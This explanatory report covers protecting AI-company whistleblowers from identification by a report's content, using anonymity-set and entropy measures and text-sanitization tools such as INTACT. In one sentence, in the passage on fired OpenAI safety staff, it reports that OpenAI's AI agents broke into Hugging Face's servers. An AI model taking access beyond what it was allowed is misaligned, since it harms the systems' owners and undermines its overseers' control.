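# Generalizing, delaying and pooling safety reports to protect the people who make them

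## Why the content of a report can identify its author

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of danger or wrongdoing inside an organization, by a current or former worker, to a person or body that might be able to stop it. At companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their time, these disclosures often concern safety, such as a test result the company misstated or a safeguard its own staff consider weak. The person who makes the report (the reporter) may send it to an office inside the company (the developer), a regulator, a nonprofit or a neutral third party. Whoever receives it first is the intake body.

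Reporters have good reason to hide who they are. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of their cases. They gave a range because some records were incomplete. They drew the cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the figure may not hold for people whose reports never made the news. In an older survey by Rothschild and Miethe, 69 percent of whistleblowers lost their jobs or had to retire, according to *Blowing the Whistle in the Digital Age* (Marcum and Young, 2019). The law can forbid retaliation, as California's SB 53 does for some reports by AI staff. Anonymity makes retaliation harder in the first place, because an employer who cannot tell who made a report does not know whom to punish.

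### Hiding the channel and hiding the author

On a confidential channel somebody knows the reporter's name and promises to keep it secret, while on an anonymous channel nobody has the name, which software can now come close to achieving. *Whistleblower protection in the digital age* (Berendt and Schiffner, 2022) describes how this works in Tor, the network on which reporting tools such as SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks run. The sender's software picks three relay computers and encrypts the message so that each relay can identify only the machines immediately before and after it. The sender stays hidden unless all three relays collude.

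These measures protect the path of a message, but whether they also protect the person who sent it depends on who else could have written the same thing. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) gives the standard definition: a person is anonymous when an observer cannot sufficiently identify them within a set of people, called the anonymity set. For a safety report, the anonymity set is everyone who, as far as the observer can tell, could have made the report.

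The phrase "as far as the observer can tell" in that definition means that the size of the anonymity set depends on who is observing. The same report can have a set of thousands for a newspaper reader and of six for the reporter's manager. The set also does not grow with time. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that observers forget nothing, so people who join the company after the event do not enlarge the set, and a vaguer second version of a report cannot hide a detail that the first version revealed.

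Head count can also flatter. If one member of the set had already objected to the decision, suspicion falls there first, and adding a hundred unlikely people does nothing for what Pfitzmann and Hansen call the "likely suspects". (The effective anonymity set size, a measure that allows for uneven suspicion, comes out smaller than the head count in such a case.)

Through most of the document, their definitions assume that the observer learns nothing about the sender from what the message says. This is reasonable for people who design networks, since encryption hides the text from anyone watching the line. But encryption cannot hide a message from its recipient, and a safety report does no good until somebody reads it. That reader is often the employer. Even when a regulator reads the report first, the employer will usually see the questions the regulator asks next.

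### Five routes to a name

Berendt and Schiffner regroup earlier catalogues of threats to anonymity into five, according to what a reporting system can do about each.

1. Direct cues, such as a legal name, an employee number, a fingerprint on paper or a username that gives its owner away. A well-designed system closes this route by generating the usernames itself.
2. Addresses, including email addresses, telephone numbers, locations and the IP address of the reporter's computer. This too has a technical fix: the system should be unable to log them.
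3. Surveillance of the evidence. Logs show who opened a file, printers and downloads leave hidden marks, and cameras record who was in the room. The reporting system has no control over any of this, and the organization may need much of it for ordinary security.
4. Metadata of the report, such as the hour it arrived, the voice on a hotline or the style of the prose. These let an observer guess at education, gender or job and so shrink the anonymity set. Putting reports into a standard form may help.
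5. The content of the message.

Berendt and Schiffner think the last of these is perhaps the largest problem. They call it "epistemic non-anonymisability" because it depends on who knows what. Their example is a report of illegal conduct that came up in a particular meeting. The people who attended know who else was there, and the person accused is often one of them. The same problem arises if only a few employees have access to the process at fault, or understand it well enough to see what is wrong. Even a report that contains no names may have only one possible author. A plainer term is "identification by content", which means working out who made a report from what it says, because few people could have known it.

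A report's content can point to its author even when the channel used to send it does not. Marcum and Young imagine an employee who types a complaint on an office computer, prints it on the office printer and mails it to the company. Invisible marks on the page show that it came from a company printer, system logs lead to the employee, and the company later dismisses the employee without mentioning the letter. The employee could have avoided this by using a home computer and a printer elsewhere, but the letter would have contained the same sentences. If only four people knew the facts in it, the company would still have had four suspects.

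Identifying a report's author usually takes more than one detail. A date, a team and the name of a test may each fit many people but together fit only two or three. Privacy researchers call such details quasi-identifiers.

### What the employer already knows

The main threat to a reporter's anonymity is therefore an employer that holds organization charts, meeting lists and access logs, and that sees either the report or the action that follows from it. Without any hacking, the employer can compare a sentence from the report with a calendar invitation, and its managers may remember who raised the same point last month. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work at will, which in American law means that the company can generally dismiss them without giving a cause. So a strong suspicion may be enough for a dismissal, and a mistaken one could harm a colleague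 who reported nothing.

Berendt and Schiffner also point out that the number of people who know a fact depends largely on decisions by managers and IT departments. Keeping meetings very small produces very small anonymity sets. So does restricting access to documents, since the list of people with permission becomes the list of suspects. Logging shortens that list further by recording who actually opened the file, and when. Companies mostly do these things for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing, some of them legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets. Still, a company could choose coarser logs or let fewer people read its logs, and Berendt and Schiffner argue that software engineers should know what logging does to anonymity sets before they build it in.

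They also suggest that reporting procedures could encourage reporters to give as little detail as possible, or could transform reports after they arrive. But they note that a report has to stay specific enough to justify an investigation. The conflict between these two aims causes most of the difficulty in protecting reporters from being identified by the content of their reports.

### Why AI developers are a hard case

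A report can identify its author partly because few people do the work it describes. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, observe that often the only people able to identify a model's risks are those who helped create it. In their hypothetical, a routine internal evaluation shows that a new model can plan and carry out damaging cyberattacks, but the company releases it with weak safeguards and publicly misstates the test results. Outsiders and most of the company's staff could not report this, so the possible reporters are roughly the evaluation team and anyone it briefed.

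Security practices divide the staff further. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting" at OpenAI, under which employees can reach only the projects for which they hold clearance. Staff working on the model o1, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes an insider's account of staff "being read in on the things they need to be". Both outlets rely on the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. If that report is accurate, OpenAI has a clearance list for each sensitive project, and the people on that list form the anonymity set for any report about the project, meaning the group who could have written it.

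In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It called on AI companies to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter's content did little to identify them, because it relied on general facts about the industry and included nothing that only a few people could have known. For the same reason, it gave regulators no particular incident to investigate. Reports sent through such a process would have to be much more revealing, and even a verifiably anonymous channel would not hide details that could identify the author.

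The fear behind that request came up again in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about why. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company later spoke of a pattern of violations without giving specifics, and it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

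Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the reason she heard was her access to an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI had granted her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. They also say that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI later that month to protect whistleblowers.

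All three worked under their own names, so their dispute does not test an anonymous channel. Their letter is still relevant to identification by content. In it they deny being the source of a press article about new model designs that are harder to monitor, and say they do not know who was, so they evidently thought the suspicion needed an answer. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, so it is unclear whether anyone there tried to infer the source from who knew the article's subject best.

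### A fictional example

Suppose a developer with 3,000 staff tests a new model for a dangerous capability, and the result is above the company's threshold. The company changes the settings and repeats the test several times until the result falls below the threshold. This pass is weak evidence of safety, because some combination of settings may well give a low score if the company tries enough of them. One of the six people who attended a meeting about the repeat runs decides to report them. Those six are among 40 people who can see the results, and the 40 are among 400 who know that the company runs such tests.

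| What the report mentions | Who could have written it | What a recipient can check |
|---|---|---|
| What people said at the meeting | 6 | Who decided what, and why |
| The sequence of results and the changed settings | 40 | Whether the runs took place as described |
| Doubts about how the company runs dangerous-capability tests | 400 | Testing practice in general |
| Unease about safety at the company | 3,000 | Almost nothing |

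The larger numbers of suspects apply only as long as the employer doesn't connect the report with the event. If a vague complaint about testing arrives two days after the meeting, management may guess which test it concerns, and the suspects are then the people who knew about the repeat runs, however general the wording. The access log can also narrow the forty if only some of them opened the results before the report came in. Gossip helps protect the reporter only if the employer takes seriously the possibility that any of the six told a friend.

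Three kinds of measure are meant to move a report down the table without making it useless. The reporter or the intake body can remove identifying details or generalize them, writing "a safety test" where the original named the test. The intake body can also delay the report, or release it in a batch with others, so that its timing no longer points to last week's meeting. Finally, it can pool reports from many people or from several employers, so that a finding no longer rests on one person's account. If several employers take part, the finding can be stated without naming the company.

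## Measuring how well a reporter is hidden and how useful a report remains

Each step down that table protects the reporter more but makes the report less useful to the recipient. Whoever edits the report therefore needs some idea of how large both effects are. Researchers who study anonymous messaging and medical data have developed several measures of protection, but they offer much less help with measuring usefulness.

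### Counting the people who could have written it

The simplest measure is the number of people who could have written the report, usually called k. In the fictional example of the repeated safety test, k is 6 if the report mentions what people said at the meeting and 40 if it doesn't.

Data protection uses the same count in a rule called k-anonymity. A table of personal data is k-anonymous if each person in it is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) credits the rule to Samarati and Sweeney in 1998. Suppose a hospital wants to publish a table of ages, postcodes and diagnoses. If only one patient in a postcode is 47, a neighbour who knows the patient's age can look up the diagnosis. So the hospital replaces ages with ten-year bands, shortens the postcodes and deletes any rows that still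 stand out, until at least k patients share each remaining combination of age band and postcode.

A common threshold for anonymity is k = 5, meaning that at least five people share each combination of identifying details. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's standard for health data treats a dataset as anonymous at this level, and that Singapore's data protection commission recommends the same number. In the paper's own test of anonymization software, a person counts as re-identified when fewer than five people share the recovered details.

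The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, proposes a test based on likelihood. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, treats data as anonymous for a given party if that party's chance of identifying someone is "insignificant in reality". The draft defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This definition fits reporters well, since retaliation is a form of different treatment. Under the draft's test, k = 5 looks weak for a safety report, because a one-in-five chance of being the author is hard to call insignificant.

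Even one in five may be too optimistic, because a manager who remembers who complained last month will not guess at random. People often read k-anonymity as a promise that the chance of re-identification is at most 1/k. *Why the k in k-anonymity does not reflect any re-identification probability* traces this reading to the case where somebody picks one of the k candidates with equal probability.

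### Allowing for uneven suspicion

Two papers from 2002 deal with this problem for anonymous email. *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity* (Serjantov and Danezis, 2002) shows how badly counting the possible senders can mislead. Its example is a relay that collects messages and, in each round, holds a few back at random. Any message that ever entered the relay might still be inside, so everyone who has ever used it could have sent the next message that comes out. The count grows without limit, although most of those people are very unlikely to have sent it.

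Their solution is to give each person a probability of being the author, as the observer sees it, and to measure how uncertain the observer remains. The measure is Shannon entropy, from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that person i is the author, and the probabilities add up to 1. H is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H is zero when the observer is certain who the author is, and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when all N people are equally likely.

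Serjantov and Danezis call H itself the effective size of the set, which is a little confusing because six equally likely people then have an effective size of 2.58. Andersson and Lundin, in *On the Fundamentals of Anonymity Metrics* (2008), propose 2^H, which converts the bits into a number of people between 1 and the head count. "Effective anonymity set size" is most useful in this sense. Someone in a set with a score of 10 is as anonymous as one of ten equally likely people, however many people the set contains.

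Now suppose one of the six people at the meeting is a known critic of the company's testing, and management thinks the critic is five times as likely to have reported as each of the others. The weights 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 add up to 10, so the critic has a 50 percent probability of being the reporter and each of the others has 10 percent. The critic contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits to H, and the other five together contribute 5 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 ≈ 1.66 bits. H is therefore about 2.16 bits, and the effective size is about 4.5.

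Andersson and Lundin also explain what the bits mean in practice. An investigator who asks the best possible series of yes-or-no questions will need, on average, at least H questions and fewer than H + 1. In this case a good opening question is whether the critic did it. Half the time that settles the matter, and otherwise five equal suspects remain, which take another 2.4 questions on average. The total is 2.2. (They doubt that entropy suits an investigator who goes through the suspects one at a time, as an employer holding interviews might.)

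If the reporter generalizes the report so that 40 people could have written it, and the critic is still five times as suspect as each of the other 39, the weights add up to 44. The critic's probability falls to 5/44, or about 11 percent, and the effective size rises to about 37.

This improvement depends heavily on how management sees the 34 people added to the set, who could see the results but weren't at the meeting. If management considers each of them only a tenth as likely as an ordinary attendee to be the reporter, the critic's probability is 37 percent and the effective size is about 13, even though the head count is still 40.

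### The most suspected person

Effective size describes the whole set, so it can be large even when one member is likely to be identified. Tóth, Hornák and Vajda show this in *Measuring Anonymity Revisited* (2004) by comparing two groups. One has 20 equally likely people. The other has 101 people, one with a probability of 50 percent and the other 100 with 0.5 percent each. Both groups have an entropy of 4.32 bits and so an effective size of 20. But an observer who always guesses the most likely person will be right one time in twenty with the smaller group and half the time with the larger one.

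| Who could have written the report | Highest probability on one person | H in bits | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 people, equally likely | 17% | 2.58 | 6 |
| 6 people, one five times as likely as each of the others | 50% | 2.16 | 4.5 |
| 40 people, one five times as likely as each of the others | 11% | 5.20 | 37 |
| 20 people, equally likely | 5% | 4.32 | 20 |
| 101 people, one with half of the suspicion | 50% | 4.32 | 20 |

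Tóth and colleagues argue that users care about their own messages, not the average, so a system should limit the probability an observer can assign to any one person. They prove that this limit also guarantees a minimum effective size, so if nobody's probability exceeds 10 percent, the effective size is at least 10. The reverse does not hold, as the group of 101 shows.

A threshold can easily go wrong here. The other 2002 paper, *Towards measuring anonymity* (Díaz, Seys and colleagues), divides H by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, and tentatively suggests 0.8 as an adequate minimum. Two suspects at 75 and 25 percent would pass with a score of 0.81. The six people at the meeting would pass with 0.84, even though management thinks it as likely as not that the critic made the report. Díaz and colleagues did say that nobody should fix a minimum before testing the measure much more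 thoroughly.

They also make a fair objection to using the highest probability alone. In a large group, one person may be well below 50 percent and still stand out because everyone else is much less likely. The critic among the 40, at 11 percent, is in this position. An employer who wants a likely culprit and doesn't need proof would start with the critic. For a reporter, the highest probability is probably the best number to look at first, followed by how far it is above the next one.

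None of these figures depends on who actually wrote the report. If one of the other five attendees wrote it, that person is better hidden with a critic in the room, at a probability of 10 percent instead of 17 percent. The critic, who did not write the report, is suspected more as a result.

### Two reports by the same person

An anonymity set that is large enough for one report may be too small for two. Suppose the reporter writes again four months later about a safeguard that doesn't work, and again 40 people could have known, but only five people belong to both groups of 40. If the employer realizes that the same person wrote both reports, the anonymity set is those five. A third report could easily reduce it to one. Each linked report narrows the set in the same way as each quasi-identifier within a single report.

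This works only if the employer connects the two reports. A shared pseudonym, a phrase such as "as I reported in March" or a recognizable writing style would be enough. Even an uncertain connection narrows the search. If the employer thinks there is an even chance that one person wrote both reports, and has no other reason to suspect anyone, each of the five people in the overlap has a probability of about 11 percent of having written the first report, and each of the other 35 has about 1 percent. Based on the first report alone, each of the 40 would have had a probability of 2.5 percent.

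This is awkward for an intake body, because a second report from the same person often makes the first one credible. It can link the two reports without telling the employer, but it then has to keep the link out of everything it sends on, including its questions.

### Why a number can mislead

The calculations above are exact, but they use an invented five-to-one ratio. In an email network, a researcher can calculate the probabilities from the traffic an attacker can see. Díaz and colleagues limit their model to this kind of problem and exclude identifying information in the message itself. They add that a result holds only for the attacker they assumed. The formulas work just as well on managers' suspicions about who made a safety report, but neither the reporter nor the intake body can observe those suspicions.

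Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024), in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*, conclude that in many cases nobody can determine with mathematical certainty the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could have made the report. The information that an observer might cross-reference is vast and often unknown to the reporter. In their invented example, Jane Doe, an employee of a paint company, reports that her manager poured a toxin down a sink "after our group meeting". Her group has five members, so the set seems to be five, but the word "after" identifies her if she was the only one who stayed behind.

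In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal document shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who form one team, earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000, but a member of the public with only the published total cannot.

A sensible approach is to repeat the calculation for a stranger, a colleague and a manager with access to the logs, and to rely on the worst result. The EDPB similarly recommends safety margins because what an observer can find out may change after the assessment. Giving a range such as "between 4 and 13" is more honest than giving a single figure, though less satisfying.

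All these measures assume that the observer wants to find one person, but an employer may not need to identify the reporter to retaliate, and better estimates would not solve this problem. Staufer and colleagues warn against relying on any threshold, because a company could dismiss a whole department of five in retaliation. The reporter would then lose their job even if k = 5 and the company could not tell which of the five made the report.

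An observer can sometimes learn about a whole group without learning which answer any one person gave. The EDPB describes an anonymous staff survey in which a manager sees only how many people chose each score. If everyone on the team took part and nobody gave more than 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member is critical.

The threshold of five comes from health data, where a stranger who has narrowed a record down to five patients usually gains little by acting against all of them. An employer with five suspects can take all five off a project or stop inviting them to meetings. Doing the same to 40 people would disrupt the employer's own work, especially if they are the people who know how to test the model. A larger group of suspects therefore makes the reporter harder to find and makes punishing everyone less practical.

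### What makes a report useful

A report is useful to the extent that it lets its recipient verify the concern, act on it and learn from it. Four questions can be used to check how useful a report remains after editing.

1. Can the recipient tell which law or commitment is at issue? A regulator can act only on conduct that its law covers, and a board will want to know which of the company's promises is in doubt. If the company promised to hold back any model that exceeds a certain threshold, the report has to make clear that the repeated test was one to which the promise applied. "A safety test" may be too vague for this.
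2. Can the recipient verify the claim? The report need not contain the proof, but it should tell the recipient what to ask for, such as the logs of all runs of a test and the settings used in each.
3. Can the recipient act in time? This depends partly on when the report arrives and partly on what it says. A regulator will set different priorities for a model that the company plans to release next week and for one that is still a year away. Unfortunately, dates also help to identify people.
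4. Can the recipient compare it with other reports? Two reports about repeated tests may describe one event or two. If one editor has written "a safety test" and another "an assessment of hazardous skills", the recipient may never notice that they belong together.

The answers depend on who is using the report. A journalist may need only a good lead, but a court needs evidence. A researcher who collects incidents from many companies may care mainly about the fourth question and not about the company's name.

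Details also differ in how much they add to a report's usefulness. Staufer and colleagues point out that in the invented paint company, the shape of the sink probably doesn't affect whether the act was illegal, but the identity of the substance may. Their most cautious version of the report says that somebody poured a liquid into a receptacle on some date in a room of the company. Any employee could have written that version, but neither the company nor a court would follow it up.

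### The risk-usefulness curve

Every possible wording of a report can be plotted on a chart by its risk to the reporter and its usefulness. Many wordings are poor choices because another wording is just as useful and less risky. For example, describing the sink is a poor choice if the description adds nothing to the case and only a few people have ever seen that sink. The wordings that have no such alternative form the risk-usefulness curve. Once a report is on the curve, protecting the reporter further makes the report less useful.

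An editor's first job is to remove details that could help identify the reporter but are of no use to the recipient. Staufer and colleagues learned from Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German organization that advises whistleblowers, that testimonies often contain unnecessary personal details. Once these are gone, hiding the reporter further makes the report less useful. The decisions then become harder, because somebody has to judge how much danger to the reporter is acceptable in order to include a given fact.

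Usefulness need not fall steadily as protection rises. In the example of the repeated test, removing what people said at the meeting enlarges the set from 6 to 40 and, if the ratio of suspicion stays the same, cuts the critic's probability from 50 to 11 percent. This step provides most of the protection. The recipient loses the account of who decided what and why, but can still ask for the logs and check them. Generalizing further, to doubts about how the company runs dangerous-capability tests, enlarges the set to 400 and cuts the critic's probability to about 1 percent. But it removes the event itself, and with it most of the report's usefulness, because the recipient has no particular run to ask about.

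For a database with known contents, a computer could in principle find the curve if people agreed on a measure of usefulness. Staufer and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for text, because the same fact can be worded in countless ways, and because judging how specific a report must be to stand up legally requires knowing a good deal about the case and the law. They conclude that neither risk nor usefulness can be scored exactly, and they use substitute measures to evaluate their own software.

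The usual proxies for usefulness compare the edited text with the original. Some estimate how similar the meanings are. Others, such as BLEU, which Krčo and colleagues use, count the words and phrases that the two texts share. These comparisons are reasonable for somebody who wants to train a model on the edited text, but they work less well for a safety report, where the allegation can depend on one word. Changing "above the threshold" to "near the threshold" keeps almost all of the wording but removes the reason to investigate. Cutting a page of personal grievances may improve the report, even though it lowers the score.

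People also disagree about what identifies someone. Papadopoulou and colleagues describe a collection of European human rights judgments in which, for 274 cases, several people independently marked what an editor should remove to protect the person concerned. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their markings scored only 0.46 when compared by whole passage and 0.79 when compared character by character. Papadopoulou and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the task, which can have more than one correct solution. The markings also didn't address whether the remaining text would still let a regulator act, which has to be judged by someone who knows what the regulator would ask for. The intake body may know that, while the reporter is more likely to know who else was in the room, so they will often have to settle the wording together.

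## Generalizing the technical detail

An editor can generalize, suppress or perturb a word or phrase that might identify the reporter. Generalization replaces it with a broader term that is still true, such as "vehicle" for "car". Suppression deletes it or replaces it with an empty phrase such as "a certain person". Perturbation rewords the sentence to avoid the term, without necessarily choosing a broader one. In an example from Staufer and colleagues, "Microsoft, the giant tech company" becomes "a leading corporation in the technology sector".

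These operations are simple, but knowing which words need them is harder, because other details in a report are often more dangerous than names.

### Clues other than names

In Staufer and colleagues' invented report about the paint company, the phrase "after our group meeting" can give away Jane Doe if she alone stayed behind, although that version names nobody. Another version names the manager, John Smith, and gives the exact date, the room and the chemical, yet it is the safer of the two for Doe. It contains nothing about the author's own position, so its author could be one of five people if staff work only within their own groups, or one of more if they move between groups. (If Smith knows that only Doe saw him, neither version protects her.)

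Even the most cautious version, which leaves nothing to investigate, has traces of its author's style. It misspells "receptacle" and puts the date before the place. Staufer and colleagues think this word order may point to a native speaker of German or Dutch.

Software that only looks for names will miss most of this. In tests by Krčo and colleagues, anonymization tools removed most of the plainly stated direct identifiers, such as names and telephone numbers, and the remaining risk generally came from indirect ones. A single rare detail can make a case recognizable. *Anonpsy* (2026) describes a program that rewrites psychiatric case histories. Two raters found one of the results moderately recognizable because it still mentioned Lyme disease, even though the distinctive events, quotations and places were gone. Clinicians often refer to such a case by its rare diagnosis, and staff at an AI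 company may likewise remember a test by the one odd thing that happened in it.

### A tool that asks the author

Staufer and colleagues built a prototype for whistleblowers in 2024. They assumed that no program can know what the author's colleagues know, so they had the author help with the editing. The prototype works in five steps.

1. The program assigns each word a level of concern. Names of people, places and organizations start at "high", as do dates, sums of money and pronouns. Misspelled, unfamiliar or surprising words start at "medium", along with other proper nouns such as book titles. Ordinary nouns, adjectives and adverbs are only "potentially" concerning.
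2. The author sees these levels as colors and can change them. Jane Doe, who knows that she alone stayed behind, could raise "meeting" to "high".
3. The program applies an operation that depends on the level and the type of word. At "medium", it replaces an ordinary noun with a broader one from WordNet, a database of how words relate to each other, and it looks up a broader category for other proper nouns in Wikidata. Names and adjectives at this level go to the next step for rewording. At "high", the program suppresses the word. A noun disappears together with the phrase around it, and a pronoun becomes "somebody".
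4. A language model turns the resulting fragments into proper sentences, which also evens out the author's style. If a word needs rewording, the program sets the probability of that word and its synonyms to zero, so the model has to find another way to put it.
5. The author reads the result next to the original and corrects it.

Some earlier programs search the web to find out how identifying a phrase is. Staufer and colleagues decided against this because whistleblowers are usually not famous and their information is often new.

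They also tried the tool on two excerpts from a whistleblower's testimony in the Hunter Biden tax case. Some changes were good, such as replacing "thousands of hours", which hinted at the witness's role, with "considerable time". Others were less good. The witness's gray hairs became "grey body covering", and "DOJ Tax", meaning the tax lawyers at the Department of Justice, became "proper noun" because Wikidata had no matching entry. The same would probably happen to an AI company's internal code names. The word "case" became "matter", "situation" and "issue" by turns, which disguises the author's style but could make a reader think of three different things. The tool also changed the substance of the testimony. In the original, the lawyers changed their approval of charges to a declination, meaning a decision not to prosecute, but in the rewritten text they "defer the approval".

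The prototype can run on the author's computer, though its optional Wikidata lookups may reveal confidential terms to an outside server. The UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for text data*, a guide for researchers who share interviews, advises them to run such tools locally. Employees of AI developers have a special reason to follow this advice, since a draft they paste into their employer's chatbot may end up in the employer's logs.

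### What the tests measured

Staufer and colleagues tested separately whether the tool hides an author's style and whether it removes identifying content.

For style they used film reviews by 62 people, 130 from each, and two programs that learn to recognize authors from their other texts. With the original reviews, the better program named the right author 98.81 percent of the time. After the tool rewrote the reviews, accuracy fell to 31.22 percent in the best case, which is still far above the 1.6 percent expected from random guessing among 62 people.

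The researchers also compared the meaning of the reviews before and after the tool rewrote them. The highest score was 0.731, on a scale where 1 means identical. The abstract gives this figure in the same sentence as the 31.22 percent, but the two come from different settings. The tool hid authors best with the larger of two language models and a lot of randomness in its choice of words, but it kept the most meaning with the smaller model and little randomness. The score compares numerical summaries of whole texts, so 0.731 does not mean that 73 percent of the facts survived.

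The attribution programs are also out of date. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that two current language models, given no list of candidates, identified who wrote about 41 percent of a set of private peer reviews, and about 15 percent after an AI had paraphrased them.

The test of content used 127 cases from the annotated collection of European human rights judgments. A detail counted as removed only if the tool had removed every mention of it. The tool removed 93 percent of the quasi-identifiers but only 53 percent of the direct identifiers, although names and case numbers should be easier to remove. It missed direct identifiers because its name finder did not recognize case numbers and its language model sometimes put a name back with a slightly different spelling, such as "Mr Sufi" for "Mr Sufy". An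 intake body that checks for leftover names should therefore also search for near matches. A model that other researchers had trained on the same collection found 92 percent of the quasi-identifiers and all of the direct ones.

The language model also added an average of 5.24 names, dates or other specific items per case that were not in the original. Some did little harm, such as a "European Supreme Tribunal". But 43.3 percent of the rewritten texts cited new article numbers, 20.5 percent contained new dates, 11.8 percent mentioned countries that may have had nothing to do with the case, and 4.7 percent named new people. Staufer and colleagues think the style of court judgments may have encouraged this, and they do not know how often it would happen with whistleblowers' reports. They have not yet tested the tool with human users.

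### Why invented facts are dangerous

An invented fact can ruin a safety report even if everything else in it is true. If the paraphrase gives the wrong date, a regulator may ask for that day's test logs, find nothing and close the matter. A wrong article number may lead the regulator to check a duty the company has met. The company can truthfully deny the false detail and use it to cast doubt on the rest. An invented name is worse, because it may put an innocent colleague under suspicion.

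These errors are also hard to correct. An intake body that receives only the paraphrase has nothing to compare it with. The reporter could spot the mistake, but may never see the final version or may have no safe way to write back. The tool's fifth step, in which the reporter checks the text, is therefore essential. But a frightened person reading a fluent text about familiar events can easily overlook a changed digit.

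Some methods deliberately replace facts with false ones. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) describes a locally run language model that substitutes other values for the real details. It caught 99 percent of the sensitive items, and the resulting text remained suitable for training other models. A plausible but false town works well in training data, but it could mislead the recipient of a safety report, who might go there.

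It is safer to show where a detail has been replaced than to hide the change. An example from the UK Data Service shows how to do this while keeping the text readable. An interviewee talks about a first workplace near Norwich and three colleagues. Replacing every specific with an X makes the passage nearly unreadable. The recommended version uses "[a local company]", "[city in Eastern England]" and "[colleague 2]", so the reader can follow who is who and see what was changed. The guide also recommends keeping a log of all changes. For a safety report, this log would need as much protection as the original, since it shows how to undo the editing.

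Brackets are an obvious mark of editing. Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* that such marks show an attacker where the sensitive terms were and may attract attention to the document. This matters less for a safety report, because the employer will regard it as sensitive anyway.

### Replacements that stay true

Pilán and colleagues developed INTACT, a method meant to produce only truthful generalizations. They call a replacement truthful if it covers the original. Every Catholic is a Christian, so "Christian" is a truthful replacement for "Catholic", but "Protestant" is not.

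INTACT starts from a document in which somebody has already marked the risky phrases. For each phrase, a language model lists five broader replacements, from the most specific to the most general. For "Catholic", the list begins with "Christian" and ends with "believer in a particular faith". The same model then gets the edited document with a candidate in place and makes five guesses at the original phrase. INTACT chooses the most specific candidate for which every guess is wrong, in this example "monotheist". If the model can guess the original from all five candidates, INTACT uses a bare label such as "organization". Names and code numbers always get a label, and a fixed rule reduces a full date to the month and year.

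Pilán and colleagues applied this to 1,268 court cases. The most specific candidate was good enough for 53 percent of the phrases, while about 22 percent ended up with a bare label. A human evaluator checked a sample of 600 phrases and judged 93.2 percent of INTACT's replacements truthful, compared with 19.7 percent of the synthetic replacements made with Presidio, Microsoft's anonymization software. Presidio had, for instance, changed Turkish, Polish and British people into Brazilians, Canadians and Mexicans. INTACT protected people's identities almost as well as deleting every marked phrase. A program trained to identify the people in the cases succeeded about one time in ten, less than one percentage point more often than it did after deletion.

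Still, if 93.2 percent of replacements are true, a report with fifteen of them will contain one false statement on average. Another 15 percent of the replacements were true but no broader than the original, such as "jobless" for "unemployed", so they hid nothing.

A more basic problem is that the guessing model can draw only on the document and its training data. It could never guess an internal code name from "a test of hacking skills", so INTACT would accept that replacement as safe, even though the company's managers would recognize the test immediately. The method is therefore likely to underprotect details that only insiders know. For these, the reporter has to judge which colleagues would recognize the event from the new wording.

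Several groups have since worked on keeping more of the text. The method in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first identifies what the writer is trying to communicate. It then keeps or generalizes the details needed for that and suppresses those that mainly help a reader infer something about the writer. It treats clues in groups, because several harmless remarks can together reveal a person's age or job. In tests on two sets of Reddit-style posts, it reduced a language model's success at inferring such attributes from 65 to 35 percent on one set and from 61 to 41 percent on the other. It scored at least 0.998 out of 1 for not inventing content. An older method that doesn't sort details by purpose protected writers better on the second set, reducing the model's success to 33 percent, but scored lower on the measures of how usable the text remained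 (0.72 against 0.92).

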